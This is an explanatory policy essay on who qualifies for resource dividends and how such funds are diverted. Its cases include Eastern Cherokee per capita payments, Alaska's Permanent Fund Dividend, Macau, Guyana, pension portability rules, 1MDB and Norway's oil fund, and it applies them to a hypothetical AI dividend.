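The Eastern Band owns a casino in Cherokee, North Carolina. In 2012 it paid half of the profits to its members, and each received slightly more than $7,000, according to *Eastern Cherokee gaming per capita payment was about $7K* (2012). These are called per capita payments because every member gets an equal amount. The tribe pays adults automatically in June and December, according to its *Per Capita Information*. It keeps each child's share in a trust fund until the child is at least 18, as its *2026 EBCI Minors Trust Fund GenWell Program Summary* (2026) explains.

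The tribe also owns a cannabis business and began paying members a share of its revenue in April 2026 (McKie B.P., 2026, *Growing and growing*).

The tribe's *Enrollment* page lists two main requirements. An applicant must have a direct ancestor on the Baker Roll, a 1924 list of the tribe's members, and at least one-sixteenth Eastern Cherokee "blood". The roll records each person's degree of Cherokee blood, and Congress made it the final roll for membership in 1931, according to the National Archives' *Native American Heritage*.

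The fraction comes from family records, not from a genetic test. Suppose a woman on the roll was fully Cherokee, and she and her descendants all had children with people who had no Cherokee ancestry. Her child would be one-half Cherokee, her grandchild one-quarter, her great-grandchild one-eighth and her great-great-grandchild one-sixteenth. The next generation would be one thirty-second Cherokee and could not join, even if the family had never left tribal land. A member who moved to Tokyo would stay on the roll, because the tribe has no residence requirement.

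Applicants pay for their own DNA tests, which are used only to prove who their parents are. A draft ordinance from the Eastern Band (2016) sets out the detailed procedure. People can apply at any time, but must supply all their documents by 15 September to share in the December payment. Only the birth parents' ancestry counts for an adopted child, so members cannot bring a child who lacks the required descent into the tribe by adoption.

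The tribe does not let its members belong to another tribe. Under its enrolment application (2024), anyone who loses membership because of false statements must repay all the money the tribe has paid them.

The tribe governs itself and had a membership roll seven decades before it had a casino, so membership isn't just a way to share casino profits. If it were, these rules would seem harsh. Many countries also pass citizenship from parent to child, though they don't usually require a minimum fraction of ancestry.

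### Do casino payments lead tribes to expel people?

When a group divides a fixed sum equally, its members can increase their own shares by removing others. If 1,000 people share $10 million, each gets $10,000. If they expel 200, the remaining 800 get $12,500 each. Turtle Talk's *Gabe Galanda on NIGC Per Capita "Deregulation" and Disenrollment* quotes a federal appeals court that linked the growing number of disputes over disenrolment, the removal of members from a tribe's roll, to the rise of casino payments.

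*The Reluctant Watchdog* (Galanda, 2016) estimates that more than 15% of the 567 tribes then recognised by the US government, or at least 85, had disenrolled people. Galanda criticises the practice, and the estimate relies partly on anecdotes. *Curing the Tribal Disenrollment Epidemic* finds a close correlation over the past century between payments to individual members and mass disenrolments, so the problem is older than casinos.

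Casinos and disenrolment could be correlated for other reasons. Tribes that are already divided might be more likely to open casinos, or a casino might attract people with doubtful claims to membership. The economist Anna Malinovskaya tried to test whether casinos cause disenrolment by using instrumental variables, a method that relies on something that makes a casino more likely but should have no other effect on disenrolment. She chose geographic features, such as whether a reservation is near a city, a major highway or a state with no casinos. If tribes in these places disenrol more people, casinos are a likely reason.

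Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship Shows Tribes with Gaming Operations are 30% More Likely to Disenroll Members* (2021) summarises a study of tribal expulsions, banishments and refusals to admit eligible people. The study finds that having a casino makes a tribe considerably more likely to take these actions.

However, Malinovskaya could test only the effect of running a casino, not the effect of the payments. A casino also brings jobs, contracts and political power to fight over. In the full sample of 327 tribes, the geographic measures were too weakly related to casinos to give reliable estimates. A nearby city might also affect membership in ways unrelated to casinos, for example if more people marry outside the tribe.

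Tulalip News' *Tribal Membership Revocations* calls the connection between falling casino payments and disenrolment "somewhat hypothetical", but its writers knew of no tribe without gambling that had disenrolled anyone. The tribes in the three best-known cases it discusses, the Pala and Chukchansi in California and the Nooksack in Washington State, had all been paying casino money to members.

The Eastern Band also had a dispute over its membership roll, and in 2002, five years after the casino opened, members voted in a hard-fought referendum to audit the whole roll. The audit cost $746,000 and found 303 people with no direct link to the Baker Roll and another 50 with too little Cherokee blood, according to *Cherokee adopts Baker Roll list as basis for tribal membership*. A new ordinance targeted the group of 50.

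At 2012 rates, removing all 353 people would have freed about $2.5 million a year, or less than $200 for each member of a tribe of roughly 15,000. Money alone seems a weak motive for that, although some members may have cared about it. In a tribe of a few hundred people with a busy casino, the same number of expulsions could double each remaining member's payment.

Casino income probably makes tribes more likely to expel members, but the evidence does not show that greed explains most expulsions. Most tribes with casinos have not had a reported case. Alaskans have less reason to exclude someone, because removing one person adds almost nothing to anyone else's dividend, though a majority could still gain by excluding a large group such as recent immigrants. In Guyana and Macau, the government fixes the payment in advance, so excluding people saves public money instead of directly raising everyone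 else's share.

### Five people under four rules

The differences are easier to see with the same five people in each place:

- A guest worker has spent three years there on a temporary work permit.
- A student aged 20 grew up there, is spending the year at a foreign university and plans to return.
- A refugee has had official refugee status for two years and lives there.
- A child of six was born abroad to a local parent and now lives there with that parent.
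- An emigrant left for good twelve years ago and has kept her citizenship, resident card or tribal membership.

| Person | Alaska | Macau since 2025 | Guyana | Eastern Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest worker | No | No, because a work permit is not a resident card | No | No |
| Student abroad | Yes, after six months' residence before leaving and with the required visits | Yes, automatically if a parent qualifies, otherwise on application | Yes, if in Guyana to register | Yes |
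| Refugee | Yes | Only with a resident card | No, unless she becomes a citizen | No |
| Child born abroad | Yes, after a full year and with an eligible sponsor | Yes, with a resident card and an eligible parent | Not until 18 | Yes, if enrolled, but the money stays in trust |
| Long-term emigrant | No | No, unless an exception applies; yes until 2024 | Yes, if she comes back to register | Yes |

None of the four rules bases eligibility on contribution. All four exclude the guest worker, who may have cleaned the casino or welded the pipeline, but allow payments to the student, who may have contributed nothing yet. The "No" boxes apply to a refugee and a guest worker with neither Cherokee ancestry nor Guyanese citizenship.

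In Alaska, people qualify by belonging to the community that lives there now. The 1980 law described the state's natural resources as belonging to the people "as Alaskans", and anyone with a secure immigration status can become an Alaskan by moving there and intending to stay. The payment may even attract some newcomers. People who leave for good stop being Alaskans and lose their share, even if they lived there for forty years.

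Macau used to pay anyone who was legally a resident. It now also expects recipients to have what Cheong called "strong links to Macau", and justifies this by citing local living costs. This makes the payment a little more like help with household bills, although people with the same type of resident card still receive the same amount regardless of income.

Guyana treats the money as belonging to its adult citizens. It requires them to register in person in the country to prevent fraud, but being there does not make anyone more entitled. If officials could identify people abroad as reliably as people at a counter in Georgetown, there would be little reason to keep this requirement.

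The Eastern Band pays its members, and membership depends on descent. Members keep their shares wherever they live, but outsiders cannot join by moving to tribal land, working there or marrying a member.

If an American AI dividend used Guyana's rule, the retired nurse in Lisbon would have to fly home to register. The farmer in Malawi would not qualify under any of the four rules, because each covers only members of a community that already owns the resource.

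## Could a dividend follow a person who moves?

An Alaskan who moves away for good loses the whole dividend, even after forty years in the state. A member of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians who moves to Tokyo still receives her full dividend. Under pension treaties, each country generally pays a partial pension based on the years a person was covered there. A fund could also divide its dividend by years, but its designers would have to adapt the treaty rules rather than copy them.

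### What the treaties cannot do for a dividend

Totalization adds up contribution records, but dividend programs don't create any. Macau pays residents who have never worked, and receiving one year's payment doesn't help them qualify for the next. If an Alaskan moved to Macau, the two governments would have no insured periods from their dividend programs to combine.

The main problem for someone who moves away from Alaska is that she loses the dividend because she no longer lives there, and she probably won't get another because few places have a fund. Totalization, which adds up periods spent in different places, would not solve this. It helps people who fall short of a long minimum, and Alaska requires little more than one year of residence.

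The pro-rata part of the treaties is more useful. A country could pay a fraction of its dividend for each year a person lived there, wherever she lives now. It would need a record of residence rather than contributions. Alaska nearly has one because people apply for its dividend every year, and the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Alaska Migration Data* lists the applications among the state's main sources on migration. But the record has gaps. *Alaska Economic Trends* (2022), the department's magazine, notes that some newcomers leave before they can apply, and that soldiers apply less often than other people because they must first claim Alaskan residency.

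The United States has no national population register. A federal fund would have to reconstruct people's years of residence from tax returns and similar records, or start counting from its first applications.

### Pensions earned by living in a country

The Netherlands and Canada both pay state pensions that build up with years of residence. The Dutch pension, the AOW, automatically insures everyone who lives or works in the country. Each insured year in the 50 years before pension age earns 2% of a full pension, according to *Building up an AOW pension* from the Dutch social insurance bank (SVB). People born since 1950 need at least one insured year to get any AOW pension.

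The pension age is 67 in 2026 and rises to 67 years and three months in 2028, according to IamExpat's *AOW pension in the Netherlands*. SVB's *AOW pension in brief* gives the full monthly rate after tax from January 2026 as €1,558.15 for someone living alone and €1,067.70 for someone sharing a home with another adult. Each year of residence earns 2% of the full rate, which is worth about €31 or €21 a month, respectively, for life. A person who arrives at 37, stays for thirty years and lives alone gets 60% of the full rate, or about €935 a month.

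Insured people pay AOW contributions on their income, but those with no income pay nothing and still build up their 2% a year. Emigrants stop building up rights when they leave, unless they pay to continue. To do so, they must apply within a year of leaving, have been insured for at least one full year and be below pension age, according to NetherlandsWorldwide's *Voluntary insurance under the AOW pension scheme*. They can continue for up to ten years.

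Canada's Old Age Security is closer to a dividend because it comes out of general taxes. At 65, a person gets one fortieth of a full pension for each year she has lived in Canada since she turned 18. The full pension was about C$740 a month at the start of 2026 for people under 75, and people with high incomes have to repay some or all of it. Canada has separate minimums for people at home and abroad:

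- Someone living in Canada needs at least 10 years of residence and must be a citizen or legal resident.
- Someone living abroad needs at least 20 years, and must have been a citizen or legal resident just before leaving. A pensioner with fewer than 20 years who moves away loses the payments after about six months.

A pensioner with 19 years of residence in Canada gets 19/40 of a full pension if she lives in Toronto, but nothing if she lives in Lisbon. With 20 years, she would get half a pension in either city. Canada's social security agreements ease this cutoff by counting periods in the partner country towards the minimum years required, though not towards the amount paid.

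Paying pensioners abroad has not overwhelmed the Dutch scheme. DutchNews (2026) reports that 340,000 of its 3.7 million pensioners, about 9%, live abroad. The SVB expects this to rise to 470,000 out of 4.6 million by 2040, or just over 10%. Many pensioners abroad receive only partial pensions, so their share of the money is probably smaller than their share of the pensioners.

The Netherlands and Canada both top up the incomes of their poorest pensioners, but neither pays this supplement to people who have settled abroad. In the Netherlands, 56,000 people received it in 2025. Pensioners do not earn these supplements through contributions, but that cannot be the whole reason for the restriction, because they do not earn Old Age Security that way either, and Canada pays it worldwide. The restriction seems to depend on whether the amount is based on past years or present need. A dividend that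 paid everyone the same amount would be easier to export than an income top-up.

### Fifteen years in one country and ten in another

Take a woman who has lived for 15 years in country A, 10 in country B and 15 in country C. A's fund pays a full dividend of $1,000 a year, B's pays $400, and C has no fund. If A and B both use a 40-year scale like Canada's:

- A pays 15/40 × $1,000 = $375.
- B pays 10/40 × $400 = $100.

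She gets $475 a year, wherever she lives. Under a residence-only rule like Alaska's, she would get $1,000 a year while she lived in A, $400 in B and nothing in C.

The minimums matter as much as the fractions:

| Rule in A and B | Her yearly payment in C | Her yearly payment if she returns to A |
|---|---|---|
| 40-year scale, no minimum | $475 | $475, rising with each further year |
| Dutch scale of 50 years | $380 | $380, rising with each further year |
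| 40-year scale with Canada's minimums | $0 | $375, from A alone |
| The same, with a treaty between A and B | $475 | $475 |
| Residence only | $0 | $1,000 |

With Canada's minimums and no treaty, she gets nothing in C because she has fewer than 20 years in either A or B. If A and B count each other's years, she has 25 and both pay. Totalization would therefore be useful for a dividend only if the funds set long minimums. It would be simpler to set no minimums and send very small payments several years at a time.

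A pension starts near the end of a career, but a dividend would be paid throughout life, which makes accrual less attractive than the $475 suggests. Suppose each country's full dividend stays the same and the woman lives in A, then B, then C. In her first year in A, she receives only one fortieth of the full dividend, or $25. Over the whole 40 years, she receives $14,425 under accrual and $19,000 under the residence-only rule. If she then remains in C, her total under accrual becomes the larger one in the tenth year after that. A woman who never leaves A receives $20,500 over 40 years under accrual instead of $40,000, although A could use the savings to raise the full dividend.

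A new fund would also have to decide whether to count the years before it existed. Ignoring them would mean that nobody gets a full dividend for 40 years, but counting them would repeat the feature of Alaska's first plan that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in *Zobel v. Williams*. Children are another difficulty, because Canada starts counting years at 18 and the Netherlands at about 17. A fund could pay children based on where they live and start their accrual when they reach adulthood.

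Some people would clearly gain. If the United States ran country A's scheme, the Indian engineer who goes home after six years in Seattle would keep 6/40 of the dividend, or $150 a year for life. The nurse in Lisbon, who spent her whole working life in Ohio, would keep all of hers. The farmer in Malawi has lived in neither A nor B, so she would get nothing under any row of the table. Nor would anyone who has never left C. Migrants are less than 4% of the world's population, and most of them do not live in countries that are likely to have a large AI fund.

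### What EU law lets people take with them

Exporting a benefit is normally a country's own choice, but European Union members have given up much of that choice. The regulation that coordinates their pensions also lays down which benefits a person can receive in another member state:

- **Old-age, survivors' and disability pensions** go with the recipient in full. This includes the AOW, although residence is enough to earn it.
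- **Family benefits** cover a worker's children who live in another member state as if they lived in the paying one.
- **Unemployment benefit** normally lasts three months for someone who goes to look for work elsewhere in the Union, and the paying state can extend this to six.
- **Special non-contributory cash benefits**, such as some tax-funded top-ups to a minimum income, stay in the country of residence. Each government has to list its own in an annex to the regulation.
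- **Social assistance**, or ordinary poverty relief, falls outside the regulation.

A universal AI dividend fits none of these categories, so the regulation would probably not make it exportable. But a dividend paid only to people over 65 might count as an old-age pension, and the government would then have to keep paying it to recipients who moved to Spain.

Austria tested how freely a paying state can set the amount. In January 2019 it began adjusting family allowances and related tax credits to prices in the country where the child lived. A carer who worked in Vienna and had children in Romania received less than a colleague whose children lived in Vienna. Parents whose children lived in a country more expensive than Austria received more.

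Holzmann's *The portability of social benefits across borders*, written before the courts settled the matter, sets out the case for such adjustments. Allowances for two children can amount to a large part of a local wage in a poorer member state, so they work rather like a wage subsidy for taking a job in a richer one. Holzmann added that any adjustment would also have to apply to the children of the paying country's own citizens.

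The European Commission took Austria to the Court of Justice, which ruled against the adjustment on 16 June 2022 in *Commission v Austria* (case C-328/20). The regulation forbids a state from reducing family benefits because the child lives in another member state. The Court also found indirect discrimination, because the rule mainly affected migrant workers, who helped finance the benefits on the same terms as Austrians. Austria made no adjustment for price differences between its own regions.

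The ruling binds only EU members. Holzmann reports that France's constitutional court, in a case about pensions for former soldiers in Africa, had little objection to lower payments in cheaper countries but did not allow France to pay people differently because of their nationality. An AI fund outside the EU could thus pay the nurse less in Lisbon than in Ohio. Whether it should depends on what the money is for. Help with living costs, as Macau describes its payments, can reasonably vary with prices. If the dividend is a return on property the nurse partly owns, an adjustment makes little sense, because companies do not adjust dividends for prices where their shareholders live.

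### Does Alaska's dividend attract people or keep them?

Economists have reason to expect people to move for a dividend. Goldsmith (2010), in *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend*, calls Alaska's dividend a "population magnet" and compares it to Hawaii's beaches, which are also free to anyone who becomes a resident. The attraction should be strongest for large, poor families with no job to keep them elsewhere. Many Alaskans suspected that the dividend had attracted a man who settled in the wilderness with his wife and 15 children in the early 2000s. At the 2009 rate of $1,305 per person, a family of 17 would have received $22,185 a year.

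In a 1984 survey, nobody reported moving to Alaska for the dividend, and almost nobody had stayed because of it. But the programme was new, people did not know whether it would last, and that year's dividend was only $331. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how people would respond to a payment they have come to rely on.

Goldsmith also roughly estimates that the dividend added 15,000 to 20,000 residents, or 2–3% of the population. They came for some of the 10,000 jobs created when Alaskans spent their dividends, not for the dividend itself. The estimate comes from economic models from the late 1980s, not from a count of actual migrants.

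Simply comparing migration to Alaska before and after the dividend began in 1982 would be misleading, because more people were already moving there just before it began. Jones and Marinescu's 2021 online appendix attributes this mostly to the growth of the oil industry. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted mix of other states that resembled it before the first payment, and found no effect on the employment rate. They treated migration as something that might distort this result, and did not estimate how the dividend affected it.

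In *Cash Transfers and Migration*, James and Watson (2024) concluded from a newer survey experiment that state cash payments would probably draw new residents. Participants named a state where they would like to live and estimated their chance of moving there within three years. Before estimating, some imagined that the state paid every resident $2,000 a year, while others imagined a tax cut or higher wages of the same value. James and Watson combined the answers with earlier research on how many Americans move to escape taxes. However, saying you might move is much easier than moving, so the survey answers may overstate how many people would come.

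The dividend has not stopped people from leaving Alaska. By mid-2025, more people had moved out than in for 13 years in a row, according to the Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Alaska's population grew 0.2 percent from 2024 to 2025* (2026). In the last of those years, the net loss was 1,740 people out of about 739,000. More might have left without the dividend, but any effect it has is too weak to outweigh jobs, housing and the winters.

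Two studies looked at moves within Alaska, where the dividend is the same everywhere. In a Stanford honours thesis, *Effects of Transfer Income on Migration and Rural Unemployment*, Kurland (2017) found that more people moved from remote villages to cities when the dividend was larger, perhaps because the money paid for the move. *A Spatial Panel Analysis of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend's Role*, which covers moves between boroughs from 2001 to 2023, found no conclusive link. Goldsmith suggests the dividend has the opposite effect on some villagers, who can afford to stay where there are few jobs because they receive it.

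A dividend of this size probably raises Alaska's population a little. In 2009 the dividend added only about 3% to average income, so the evidence can't be used to predict the effect of a payment that people could live on.

### Money that goes with people and money that keeps them at home

Research on poorer countries helps to show whether a payment made at home reduces emigration, which evidence from Alaska cannot show. Clemens (2022), in *Do Cash Transfers Deter Migration?*, reviewed evaluations of cash programmes, several of which chose the recipient villages or households at random. Most programmes increased migration. Poor people often want to leave but cannot afford to, and the cash helps them pay for the move or borrow for it.

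Payments reduced migration when people had to be present to receive them. India's rural employment scheme offers 100 days of paid work a year to any villager who turns up, so fewer people leave for richer regions. A scheme in the Comoros also required work, but each household could choose who did it. Many sent an older woman with no plans to travel, and younger relatives used the money to emigrate. Clemens concludes that to reduce migration, a work or presence requirement must be strict, apply to the potential migrant and last as long as the intended effect.

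A residence-only dividend meets all three conditions. If it were large, it could keep people in a declining town or a bad job because they would lose it by leaving. An accrued dividend would not hold them back, because they would keep what they had earned. The evidence gives little reason to expect that sending money to people like the farmer in Malawi would reduce immigration to rich countries, though politicians there may hope so. A dividend of $42 a year would hardly affect migration, while a few hundred dollars might help some families send a son abroad.

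### Waiting periods

Alaska requires newcomers to be residents for a full calendar year before they qualify for a dividend, so they wait more than a year for their first payment. Someone who settled there on 31 December 2024 was a resident for all of 2025 and could be paid in October 2026, after 21 months. Someone who arrived three days later had to be a resident for all of 2026 and could expect the first payment in October 2027, after 33 months.

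The wait discourages people from coming just to collect a cheque, but it also hurts people who move for ordinary reasons. If A and B both had such a rule, a family moving from A to B would lose A's dividend at once and get nothing from B for a year or two. The two governments could agree that A keeps paying until B starts, or that B counts the years in A towards its waiting period, which would be totalization on a very small scale.

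If the dividend accrues with each year of residence, a waiting period is almost unnecessary. A person who comes for one year earns only one fortieth of the full dividend, which gives them little reason to falsely claim to have moved.

### Claiming twice, or not at all

Two funds that base eligibility only on residence can both pay the same person if they define residence loosely. If each requires a person to be present for more than half the year, as Macau does, nobody can meet both requirements through physical presence alone. But exceptions for permitted absences can still allow double payment. A student from country A who spends the year at a university in country B might qualify in A as absent with permission and in B as a resident.

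Larger problems arise when countries use different rules, even if everyone follows them. If the United States paid its citizens everywhere and Portugal paid everyone living in Portugal, the nurse in Lisbon would receive two dividends. If India paid only people living in India, the engineer in Seattle would receive none.

A and B could use the EU's rule for parents who qualify for family benefits in two member states. One state pays first, usually the one where a parent works, and the other generally adds the difference if its own benefit is higher. Under this rule, a person who qualified in both A and B would get $400 from B and $600 from A, so she would never receive more than the larger dividend. With accrual, the two countries would only have to agree that each calendar year counts in just one of them. Governments would still need to exchange records to enforce this and to learn when a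 recipient abroad has died.

The Netherlands pays a higher pension to people who live alone than to those who share a home. Abroad, it pays the higher rate only in countries where an agreement lets it check people's circumstances. A dividend that paid every adult the same amount would avoid this check.

### How a large dividend would affect immigration rules

New arrivals would cost existing residents very little with a fund on the scale of the Sanders fund. If $350 billion a year went to everyone in the United States, another million residents would lower each person's payment by about $3. The dividend would also do little to attract migrants, since most people who move from a poor country to a rich one gain far more in wages.

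That changes if AI makes the payments much larger and jobs scarcer. At $20,000 a person, a family of five would gain $100,000 a year by moving to the country, even if none of them found work. A million newcomers would receive $20 billion a year, and each existing resident would lose about $59. That loss is still small for any one voter, but politicians could easily campaign on it.

According to Goldsmith, if people could move in freely, the larger population would reduce each payment, drive up land prices and strain public services. Employers could capture part of the dividend by offering lower wages, since the dividend would make up the difference. In theory, people would keep arriving until the advantage of living there had gone. Alaska cannot close its border to other Americans, but a country can close its own, and a large dividend would give its voters a new reason to do so.

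A government could also admit foreigners but not pay them the dividend, as Alaska does with people on temporary visas. Employers would get their workers, and existing residents would keep the money. But the government would save money every year that it delayed giving someone permanent status. Paying only citizens, as Guyana does, would give it a similar incentive to tighten the rules on naturalisation.

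Under accrual, newcomers would build up their dividend gradually. If the full dividend were $20,000, someone who arrived this year would earn $500 for the first year, and a refugee who came at 40 would have 25 fortieths, or $12,500, by 65. This removes most of the incentive to move for the money, and voters may find it easier to accept. But neighbours living under the same laws would receive very different amounts for decades, and this kind of ranking by length of residence troubled the justices in *Zobel*.

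## How do governments divert funds or cut the payments?

Alaska does not guarantee the size of its dividend, even to people who meet every condition. In 2026 it paid each recipient $1,200, about a third of the amount due under the formula in state law. The legislature kept the rest for public services.

Political capture diverts a fund to serve those in power or an organised group, but not every diversion is capture. If a prime minister steals from a fund, or a legislature openly spends its income on schools, less is left for everyone else, but the legislature may be doing what voters elected it to do. Politicians can also choose a fund's investments for political reasons, or promise its money to voters just before an election.

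### Theft in Malaysia

1MDB was a Malaysian state investment company that the federal government took over in 2009, the year Najib Razak became prime minister. The US Department of Justice, which traced the money through American banks, alleged that senior officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from it by 2015. It alleged that they spent some of the money on a superyacht, paintings and the production of *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Najib received about $681 million in his personal bank account and said it was a gift from Saudi royalty.

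1MDB had no oil income and borrowed most of its money, including $6.5 billion from bonds that the American bank Goldman Sachs arranged. The thefts therefore left Malaysian taxpayers with debts as well as an empty fund.

The company had a board of directors, but major decisions needed written approval from the prime minister, Najib, who was also finance minister and chaired the company's board of advisers. The first chairman of the board of directors resigned in 2009, soon after managers sent $700 million to a company that the board had not approved. The thefts continued for years. When Malaysian investigators closed in on Najib in 2015, he replaced the attorney general. The domestic case resumed only after he lost the 2018 election. In December 2025, a Malaysian court sentenced him to 15 years in prison for abuse of power and money laundering.

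### Norway keeps its technology shares

Nobody stole anything in Norway. The dispute there is about whether politicians should decide which companies the fund owns.

In 2004, Norway's parliament gave the country's oil fund ethical guidelines that, among other things, barred it from investing in companies involved in serious violations of people's rights in war. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to drop, and the central bank, which runs the fund, decided. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar because the Israeli authorities use its bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank. *Norway pauses ethical divestment after US panned targeting of Israel-linked firm* reports that the US State Department said it was "very troubled" by the sale.

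On 4 November 2025 Norway's minority Labour government asked parliament to suspend the oil fund's ethics guidelines, and parliament agreed the same day. The vote was 85 to 17, and Labour voted against its usual allies, according to Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025). The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund's ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025) reports that the government wanted to avoid a forced sale of Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government.

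Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, feared that Caterpillar would become a "template" for other companies. Bloomberg's *Norway Averted $230 Billion Tech Sale With Oil Fund Ethics Pause* (2025) reports that the technology holdings at stake were worth as much as $230 billion, or about 11% of the fund. Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren't at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the decision "had no root in reality" because the council was not about to recommend selling those shares.

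Under the temporary rules, the council may not recommend new exclusions. It can only warn the central bank about a company, and the bank may then talk to the company, vote its shares or sell them within its ordinary mandate, as Chief Investment Officer's *Norway Pension Giant's 'Ethical' Investment Policy Placed on Hold by Parliament* explains. The council used to publish its recommendations, but it does not publish these warnings, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. A committee reviewing the whole framework had until 15 October 2026 to report, and parliament will have the final say.

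Stoltenberg's supporters can argue that the ethical rules were themselves political and that the suspension protected the returns on Norwegians' savings. That is a fair argument for looser rules, but a weaker one for dropping the existing rules in a day, when they threatened to produce an expensive result. *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the implied message is that a large enough company is safe from divestment whatever it does. It is hard to tell from outside whether American pressure also mattered, because both that pressure and Stoltenberg's worry about the technology shares came before the vote.

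### Cash before an election

In Mongolia's 2008 election campaign, one of the two main parties promised every citizen 1 million tögrög from mining income, and the other then promised 1.5 million. The new government set up a Human Development Fund to pay for the promises, and for a time every citizen received 21,000 tögrög a month, about $17. The mines were not yet earning enough to cover this, so the government took advance payments from mining companies and borrowed. The universal payments ended in 2012, and later budgets had to cover the debt (Ying Yeung and Stephen Howes, *Resources-to-Cash: A Cautionary Tale from Mongolia*, 2015).

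Guyana's parties also competed with offers of cash before the September 2025 election. President Irfaan Ali then announced the country's second cash grant (OilNOW, *President Ali says every Guyanese over 18 to get $100k payout*). If it reaches as many people as the first, it will cost roughly $290 million. The government had repeatedly cautioned against relying too heavily on such spending, and says most of its oil revenue should go to infrastructure and development.

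Not every such promise should count as capture, since parties are supposed to offer voters things and then deliver them. Guyana at least had the oil money when it paid, whereas Mongolia paid without having the money. But in both countries politicians chose how much to pay and when. An incumbent can then pay generously before an election and cut back afterwards, and the opposition can respond only by promising more. The founders of Alaska's dividend wanted to avoid this, so they had a formula set the amount.

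### Alaska's formula

The rule that Alaska adopted in 1982 is still in its statutes. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets it out:

1. Add up the fund's net income for the last five fiscal years and take 21% of the total. Net income here means realised income, such as dividends, rent and profits from selling shares. It leaves out gains on shares that the fund still holds.
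2. Move half of that amount into a separate dividend account.
3. Divide the account by the number of eligible people.

If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, the total would be $20 billion. 21% of that is $4.2 billion, and half of that, $2.1 billion, would be split among 650,000 recipients, who would each get about $3,230. Using a five-year total softens the effect of bad years, and politicians don't choose the amount.

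The legislature followed the formula for more than three decades. In May 2016 it approved the required transfer of about $1.362 billion, but oil prices had collapsed and the state was running large deficits. In June Governor Bill Walker used his power to reduce individual budget items and cut the transfer to $695.65 million. The legislature needed a three-quarters vote to override him. It met in July and did not vote to override him. Each Alaskan got $1,022 instead of about $2,000. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut "by far" his most difficult decision as governor but said there would be no future dividends without it.

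### *Wielechowski v. State*

State Senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators, Rick Halford and Clem Tillion, sued. They asked the court to declare that the dividend money moves automatically each year, without a legislative vote, and that the governor cannot veto it.

A clause in Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a special purpose. Its drafters called the practice "a fiscal evil" because they thought each reservation would take a little more control away from future legislatures. Alaska had to amend the clause in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund, which reserves part of the state's mineral income. Under the same amendment, the fund's income goes to the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law".

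Wielechowski's side argued that those last words allowed the income to go straight to residents. The state replied that the exception covered money going into the fund but not income coming out. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court agreed with the state, adding that it was not judging whether the dividend was a good idea.

The history contained evidence for both sides. The 1976 ballot summary, which Commonwealth North (2026) reproduces, described the income as available for the state to spend, but it ended with the same disputed words. In 1980 Alaska's attorney general thought that the legislature could probably pay dividends automatically, but in 1983 the same office thought this might be unconstitutional. Legislators had approved the transfer every year as a precaution. McGee (2020), in *Did the Alaska Supreme Court Get it Right in its Decision*, criticises the judges for giving the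 word "provided" an uncommon meaning. McGee represented three residents who supported Wielechowski's side in the case, so this criticism is not neutral.

After the ruling, the formula remained law but was no longer binding. Wielechowski complained that a governor could now ignore mandatory language in a statute and that "the Legislature can do the same thing", as quoted in Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. The legislature did so that year. The 2017 dividend was $1,100, while the formula would have paid more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017).

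### The 2018 law

Until 2018, almost all the money Alaska took from the Permanent Fund's earnings went to dividends. A law passed that year lets the state draw up to 5% of the fund's average value each year. It also redirected the transfers, which now go to the general fund instead of the dividend account, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections*.

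The draw for the fiscal year that began in July 2026 is $4.0 billion. These draws supply more than 66% of the state's general fund revenue, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. But the legislature never repealed the old dividend formula, so Alaska has one law that limits what it can take from the fund and another that promises residents a large part of that amount. A dividend under the formula would use about 59% of the latest draw, while the dividend the legislature approved uses 17%.

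Because nobody has agreed on a new formula, legislators negotiate the amount in each year's budget. In 2023 and 2024 they gave a quarter of the draw to dividends and the rest to services, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The Senate's finance committee later proposed making that split permanent. The Juneau Empire reported that the House majority had wanted a larger dividend in 2024, about $2,270 per person including energy relief.

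### Checking the $3,900

Keithley (2026) writes in *The Friday column* that the formula would have produced a 2026 dividend of roughly $3,900. Keithley campaigns against dividend cuts, so the figure needs checking.

The Office of the Alaska Governor put the full formula dividend at $3,650 when it presented its budget in December 2025. The Juneau Empire (2025) reported about $3,800 the same week. The Office of the Alaska Governor (2024) had given a figure of $3,892 for the previous year's dividend.

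Keithley's number may still be close, because the official estimate came out halfway through a fiscal year whose income counts in the formula. Each additional $1 billion of realised income adds $105 million to the dividend account, or about $160 per person, so a $3,900 dividend would have required about $1.6 billion more income than the state expected. The fund realised $8.2 billion that year, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026), compared with $5.9 billion the year before. It is safest to say that the formula would have paid at least $3,650 and perhaps $3,900.

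The governor asked for $2,365.9 million to pay the formula dividend. The House voted for $992.4 million, enough for $1,500 each, and the Senate for $674.1 million, enough for $1,000. The Senate's figure became law (Alaska Legislative Finance Division, *Transaction Change Detail*, 2026). It was about $1.7 billion less than the governor requested, close to Keithley's $1.8 billion. Legislators added $200 each for energy costs because the Iran war had raised oil prices and brought the state more revenue than it expected (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

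| Year | Dividend under the formula | What each person received |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,000 | $1,022 |
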